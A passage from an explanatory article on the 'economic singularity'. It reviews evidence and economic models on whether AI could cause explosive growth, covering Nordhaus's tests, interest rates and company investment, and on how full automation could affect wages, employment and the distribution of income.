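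Nordhaus also expected that, if a singularity were approaching, the stock of capital, adjusted for improvements in quality, would rise faster and faster relative to output. The ratio had instead fallen slowly since 1960, so the result was negative. Information capital had grown relative to output, but it was too small a part of total capital to reverse the trend.

If a singularity were approaching, information capital should make up a growing share of all capital, and its share did grow. The growth came mainly from intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen. Nordhaus projected that information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

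Nordhaus last tested for gains that the statistics might have missed. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that people overlooked an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley because they had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus agreed that official figures understated growth in some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the figures showed, the industries that used them would appear to get far more output from the same inputs. He found no such surge across those industries up to 2014.

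Two of the six tests were therefore weakly positive, and both put growth of 20% a year about a century or more away. Nordhaus published the paper in 2021 with the same overall conclusion. In the introduction to that version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning. The draft said quantum computers would make computing essentially free, but the published version more cautiously suggests a speed-up of 100 million times or more, equal to about four decades of progress at recent rates.

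### Can past trends rule out a sudden change?

Robin Hanson thought Nordhaus's tests set a good standard for later work. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he invited readers to find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better. He judged the model more harshly than Nordhaus did, because he thought the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution below 1. But he pointed out that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. Nordhaus's tests are evidence against one route, in which ever better capital gradually replaces labour. An explosion that began in AI research could start while capital's share of income was still near 40%.

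Extending a trend in a straight line is also a poor way to detect growth that is about to accelerate sharply. Suppose output follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 33 years. It grows by 3% a year now and grew by 2.3% a year a decade ago. A forecaster who extends this rise in a straight line will expect growth to reach 20% a year in about 240 years, but it will do so in 28. Nordhaus's choice to extend the trend in capital's share was safer, because in his model that share rises fairly steadily long before growth takes off. His projection still assumes that machines will keep replacing labour at about the pace of the early 2000s, and a new technology might change that pace.

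Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule out an acceleration, since growth rates have risen greatly before. He still gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better. He also describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. The organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth rates but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI, so their answers mostly show what people expect when they have only the recent trend in mind.

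### The Stanford tracker

In 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned Nordhaus's idea of a scoreboard into a website, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators for the United States and is updated monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and it dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it.

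The lab dropped the capital-output ratio because an explosion could raise or lower it. Companies might build up machines before automation raised output much, but later each machine would produce more and more. The ratio can also move either way in Nordhaus's own model. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output rises from 1 to about 10 as capital grows a thousandfold, and it can never exceed 32. Without the quality adjustment, the ratio eventually falls. A falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus's results table suggests.

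These were the results on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | What the lab found | Evidence for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Near its historical average | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | No break | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | No break | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | High, but not decisively so | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Still rising | Strong |
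| Capital's share of electronics, including suppliers | Flat or falling slightly | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | Flat, below its earlier peak | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to the level of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Rising since the pandemic | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Still rising | Strong |
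| Growth in energy use | Near its historical average | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Slightly above average | Mild |

The two indicators that include suppliers measure the share of customers' spending on a product that ends up with owners of capital. Part of the price of a laptop, for example, goes to the maker's workers and owners, and part goes to suppliers, who pay their own workers and owners in turn. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and the machines that make them, with no paid labour anywhere in the chain.

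For each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator strays from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming the trend has been flat since 2010. The evidence counts as mild if the indicator's actual average over the past year is higher than 80% of the simulated averages, and as strong if it is higher than 95%. An average in the lowest 20% counts as contradictory evidence.

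Even if nothing had changed since 2010, this method would rate about one indicator in five, or two or three of the twelve, as mild or strong. The lab found six. If the indicators were independent, six or more would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time, but three of them measure the growing role of software and computers, so they are not independent.

Because the simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, an indicator that has kept rising for decades can be rated "strong", the highest rating, without speeding up. The lab chose this deliberately so that a persistent trend would count as evidence, and its notes on both strong indicators describe the continuation of an old trend. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus wrote. The measures closest to an explosion, output and productivity growth, were all neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

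### What interest rates should do

Financial markets might react sooner, because investors act on what they expect to happen. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who don't expect to survive also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to treat asset prices as a forecast of when AI capable of either outcome will arrive.

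The standard formula, when people are certain about growth, is

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the original version of their argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

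The argument is much weaker if investors think an explosion is merely possible. A bond's repayment would be worth almost nothing to someone who was already immensely rich, or dead, so investors value the bond almost entirely for the case in which neither happens. If the chance of an explosion or extinction before repayment is q, the bond's price falls by a fraction q, and its yearly return rises by −ln(1 − q) divided by the number of years until repayment.

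| Chance of explosion or extinction before repayment | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the real yield on 30-year American government bonds as 2.7% in May 2026. A yield this low is hard to reconcile with near-certainty of an explosion within a decade or two. It could easily reflect a 20% chance, though, because government borrowing and many other things also move interest rates by more than 0.7 points.

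Uncertainty can even push rates down, because people who are unsure how they will fare want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. But an earlier model (Maresca, 2025) found that beliefs about transformative AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. In that model, households accumulate wealth partly for the strategic advantage it will give them. Because the two models give opposite results, low rates are not good evidence that investors rule out an explosion.

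Market reactions to news are also hard to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes a study which found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or less danger. But prices react only to surprises, so a very capable AI model could lower yields if investors had expected an even better one.

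### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify what large technology companies are investing, assuming that the companies are not destroying value. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, the forecast for that year was $755 billion, about 2.4% of American output, and Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion for 2027.

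They treat the $155 billion as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. In their model, equipment that becomes m times as productive makes it worthwhile to own m times as much. Expanding the stock and replacing what wears out over the four years from 2024 to 2027 costs

$620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75)

Setting this equal to the total spending of $2,452 billion gives m = 2.7. About three-quarters of that total was still a forecast or an estimate, but m is not very sensitive to those figures. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, m would be 2.4.

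To look further ahead, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The spending data determine the size of the jumps but not these probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the table does not show that companies see a one-in-four chance of a singularity. Nothing becomes infinite in the last scenario, either. An extra 58% spread over seven years is about 6.8% a year, far below the 20% or 30% that economists usually have in mind.

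After 2030 they assume a 4% chance of a jump each year, which they derive from share prices. Large American companies paid dividends of only 1.06% of their share price, so investors who want a return of about 8% must expect the rest to come from growth. This probably overstates the growth investors expect, because companies also return a lot of money to shareholders by buying back their own shares.

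The main weakness of the method is that investment reflects what managers believe, and managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter cite the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. They add that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win. When they repeated the calculation for each company separately, the required jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Companies could also be investing too little, if managers are cautious or want to keep prices high.

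Their results are another reason to treat low interest rates as only weak evidence against an approaching singularity. With moderately cautious investors, even the "singularity" scenario raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty offsets most of the effect of higher growth. Government bond yields might rise even less, since faster growth would make the debt easier to repay.

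### Has AI already raised productivity?

American productivity rose in 2025, and economists disagree about how much AI contributed. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the growth in American labour productivity, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to producing and using software. Software-producing industries make up about 6% of the economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

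This is compatible with the Stanford lab's finding of no break. The lab compares current growth with its trend level in 2010, using a period that includes the boom of the late 1990s, so a recovery from the slow years of the 2010s can look ordinary. The acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, so today's generative AI cannot have started it, though it may have helped sustain it.

The boom in building data centres makes the figures for 2025 especially hard to interpret. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in output over the year to the last quarter. A new data centre adds to output when a company builds it, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. To show that AI had raised productivity across the economy, one would need to find gains among the businesses that use it.

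### How early would the statistics move?

If an explosion began inside AI companies, the usual statistics would probably show it late. Statistical offices value most of a company's own research at its cost. If AI made a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive on the same budget, the measured value of their research would not change until the company sold something better.

AI sales would have to grow a great deal to affect total output. Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector at about 3% of output before the boom. If a sector of that size doubled its output in a year while everything else grew by 2%, the whole economy would grow by about 5%. The American economy grew faster than that in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

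Bontadini and colleagues expect gains to appear first among the companies that produce AI, and to reach other businesses only after those businesses reorganise their work. They therefore suggest watching the price of AI services, adjusted for quality, as an early sign. No official index of this price exists yet. Many businesses also rent AI through cloud services. National accounts often treat this rental as a running cost, so part of the capital these businesses use does not appear as theirs. A falling price would show that AI was getting better or cheaper, but not that AI itself was causing the improvement.

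Economic statistics would give more warning of some kinds of explosion than others. An explosion that needed new power stations and chip factories would take years, and during that time it should show up in electricity generation and in capital's share of electronics. A software explosion could happen too fast for the statistics to give warning. In Li and colleagues' worked example, software becomes ten times as efficient in about ten months. At that point, the Stanford lab's one-year averages would still include two months from before the explosion began.

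Measurements inside AI companies could give earlier warning than economic data. A few months after the Stanford lab rated output and productivity growth as neutral, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That doubling alone does not show that an explosion has begun.

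## What would an economic singularity do to work and wages?

The second meaning of "economic singularity" concerns jobs rather than growth. It comes from Calum Chace, who writes fiction and non-fiction about AI. Chace (2025) defines it as the moment when there are no jobs left for the vast majority of people, and thinks 2040 is a very reasonable possibility. In an earlier article about his book *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) predicted that most people would become unemployable within a few decades, because machines would do anything people do for money faster, better and more cheaply.

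Wages could fall even without explosive growth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which machines take over tasks at a steady, familiar pace and output also depends on a fixed supply of minerals. Wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, and growth then gradually stops. Growth can also explode while people keep their jobs and their wages soar, as in Nordhaus's model.

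### Why models of wages disagree

In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80, even though nearly all income goes to capital. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a millionfold increase in effective capital cuts labour's share of income to 6%, but wages still rise about 5,000-fold.

Wages rise in Nordhaus's model because machines replace workers easily but not perfectly, so each extra machine still makes a worker slightly more productive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates how easy replacement must be before wages fall. In its model, if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income. Above about 3, it lowers both.

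Korinek and Suh assume that machines can fully replace people in some tasks and cannot do the others at all. Workers are scarce at first because many tasks need them. As automation spreads, workers crowd into the remaining tasks, until some have to compete with machines. From then on a worker earns the same as a machine, because an employer can use either. The next table applies their formula to an economy with one unit of labour. The simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital.

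| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4.6 units of capital | Wage with 10 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Automation eventually pushes wages down to 0.5, which is what one machine produces. More capital raises wages, because people's remaining work becomes more valuable when machines do plenty of everything else. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation, until machines can do every task and extra capital no longer raises wages.

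In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, machines learn to do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves behind many tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

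These scenarios hold the productivity of each machine constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, each machine produces more and more, and wages explode along with output. So even perfect replacement does not keep wages low if technology improves fast enough. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to slow both production and research eventually, but they did not model both effects together.

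### The computing cost of a worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, an employer will never pay a worker more than it costs to rent enough computing power to do the same job.

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and a job takes 10^16 operations a second, the low end of the brain-speed estimates Restrepo cites. Ten chips could do the job for $20 an hour, so the wage cannot exceed that. At the high end of the estimates, 10^18 operations a second, the cap is $2,000 an hour.

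Suppose the economy has ten chips per worker and the worker earns the full $20. The ten chips together also earn $20, so labour gets half of all income. With 1,000 chips per worker and the same rent per chip, the wage is still $20, but labour gets about 1% of income. In Restrepo's model the rent levels off rather than falling to zero, because computing power always has some other productive use.

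The brain may be a poor guide to the cost of having AI do a job. Chan and colleagues estimated that AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of research tasks. If tokens cost $10 per million and the AI's work were as good as a person's, a researcher could earn at most $5 a day.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, although some workers could lose a great deal. A small group of workers could leave and recreate the old economy without AI. If the market uses everyone efficiently, the group must produce at least as much by staying, and so earn at least as much.

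The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. In Korinek and Suh's model, the group that left would also need machines. A unit of capital earns about 0.16 at the start and 0.5 after the wage collapse, so the group would pay about three times as much for its equipment and end up with the same low wage. The two models therefore give different results for total wages largely because Restrepo's workers can rebuild the old economy with their own labour alone.

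Restrepo also assumes that every kind of essential work eventually becomes cheap enough to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption for physical work, which often takes far more computing power than mathematics or logic. People might then keep some essential physical jobs for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. The share would stay above zero indefinitely only if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do those jobs.

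### The lump of labour and past automation

Many economists regard fears of permanent unemployment as a "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machines make something cheaper, people have more money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. Automation has therefore not caused lasting mass unemployment in the past two centuries.

Chace accepts most of this history but replies that machines could do the new jobs too. He cites horses as a precedent. About 22 million worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has about two million today. He also argued in 2016 that we should not count on new occupations, because 90% of American workers were in occupations that already existed in 1900. But this figure also shows that demand for familiar kinds of work can grow enough to employ a much larger population.

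In a review of Chace's book, Hanson objected that people had cited impressive demonstrations in every previous automation boom to show that "this time is different". He argued that machines could have been approaching human abilities exponentially for centuries and might still have centuries to go. He offered odds of 50 to 1 against AI with full human-level common sense within a decade. Chace's case is much stronger now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and proves famous conjectures, but it still depends on machines mastering the physical and social work that they cannot yet do.

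### Comparative advantage

Another reply is that people will have work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that everyone gains when each producer specialises in whatever it gives up least to do. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of a doctor. An hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one, but the computing power the AI doctor uses could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human doctor see the patient.

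The doctor's pay depends on how scarce computing power is. If a fifth of the computing power could provide a fifth of the value, it could replace the human appointment. That much computing power would cost $400 at the original price, so the doctor could charge up to the full $200. If the price fell to a twentieth of its original level, the same computing power would cost $20, and the doctor could charge no more than that.

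The blog argues that computing power will not lose its value in this way, because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for it. In Restrepo's model, however, when computing power limits automation, each extra unit adds less as the total grows, until its value levels off. People also cannot keep any essential kind of work to themselves forever, because it would become a weak link, and eventually it would be worth using AI for it too.

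Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that is enough to live on. Horses were still good at pulling things in 1920, but they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them. The blog acknowledges that AI could likewise drive up the price of the energy and land that people need, and now recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of either.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) quantifies this danger with a standard production model. Suppose labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 30% and land for 10%. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by about 21%, because the amount of land stays the same. Better technology would have to raise productivity by 26% to offset that fall.

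Barnett expects technology to outpace this effect for a while, but not forever. Improving productivity by 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Kremer's model, a shrinking population keeps wages from staying below subsistence. AI workers could survive on less than people need, so wages could stay below human subsistence. Barnett guesses a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance within a century.

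### Work that people want other people to do

A preference for human workers could both slow growth and protect wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls goods such as concerts "human-intrinsic", because human performers are part of what the audience pays for. In an interview that Patel published in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. He expected these to stay scarce after AI made many other things plentiful, because people are scarce.

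If everyone always spent 10% of their income on other people's labour, labour's share of income could not fall below 10%, and wages would rise with the economy. But tastes may change. Restrepo asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist were always available and combined the skills of the world's best therapists. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, the cap on wages applies to this kind of work too.

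Societies could also reserve certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh discuss priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Reserving these jobs might be hard to sustain if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human judges, or if people could no longer tell robot priests from human ones.

### Who would buy the output?

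Chace argues in his book that falling wages would reduce demand and make an economic contraction almost inevitable, and that the owners of the machines would have no customers left if everyone else starved. Hanson replies that an economy can do well if average demand keeps growing, even if the typical person's demand falls. Suppose ten people each earn $100, and then nine of them drop to $20 while the tenth rises to $1,820. Total income has doubled even though the typical income has fallen by 80%.

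The tenth person could spend the money on luxuries or on building more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment eventually takes 56% of output after the wage collapse, so most of what the economy produces is bought to expand production. Hanson is therefore right that mass poverty and growth can coexist, an outcome he says may be "ethically lamentable". A recession is still possible along the way if workers cut spending before owners increase theirs.

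### Ownership and redistribution

Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people have other income, such as from investments. The three work on automating labour at their company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Whether they are right depends on who owns the machines or receives part of the income the machines generate.

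Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discuss the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them. Accumulating capital therefore raised wages and reduced its own returns. Robots could take the place of those workers, so Trammell and Patel expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality, with the greatest fortunes going to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

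In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes their claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. In *Dos Capital*, TheZvi points out that their forecast also assumes a stable world in which heirs keep their wealth and humanity continues to thrive.

Other writers favour different remedies. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want economies to aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of growth. They support a wealth tax, a basic income and treating AI as a commons.

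| Proposal | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone the same amount | Chace objects that needs differ and that a rich society should provide more than the basics |
| Global tax on capital | Governments share out income from machines | Owners could move capital to any country that stayed out |
| Public ownership of AI or computing power | Everyone receives part of the returns | Chace thinks wholly socialised economies perform badly |
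| Slower automation | Labour stays scarce, so wages keep growing | In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy eventually gives up almost all its potential output |
| Limits on data centres | Energy and land stay affordable | The limits also reduce what AI can produce |

A tax could replace lost wages if total income grew enough. Labour receives about 61% of income in American private business, so if total income doubled while wages disappeared, a tax of about 31% on that income would replace everything workers had earned. Getting such a tax passed might be harder. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Workers could then no longer pressure governments or owners by going on strike.

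Restrepo also worries that people would lose the sense that their work improves other people's lives. Chace considers income the real problem. He is less concerned about meaning, because retired people, children and the aristocrats of earlier centuries have all found it without jobs.

### Employment in 2026

American data for 2026 show no collapse in labour income. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, reports that labour's share of income in private business outside farming fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. It did not fall further between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken excludes taxes on production and imports from total income because a recent surge in customs duties would otherwise make labour's share look smaller. His findings are compatible with the Stanford lab's "strong" rating for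 capital's share, which reflects an older trend. *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a summary of Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell, reports that employment among people of prime working age is near its all-time high.

Job losses in particular occupations or among young people starting their careers could be too small to show up in these national figures, and Prakken acknowledges that vulnerable sectors may already be affected. The figures are good evidence that mass unemployment has not begun, but little evidence of what would happen if machines could do everything. Chace expects almost everyone to have a job until machines can do the last tasks that only people can do, and unemployment to arrive like an avalanche after that.

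Labour's share of income might give an earlier warning than employment, because in Korinek and Suh's model everybody keeps working even after wages collapse. In the same model, labour's share would fall from 66% to 46% if the tasks machines can do rose from 61% to 70% of the total without any new investment. The steady share since 2022 suggests that automation has not yet outpaced investment in this way across the American economy.
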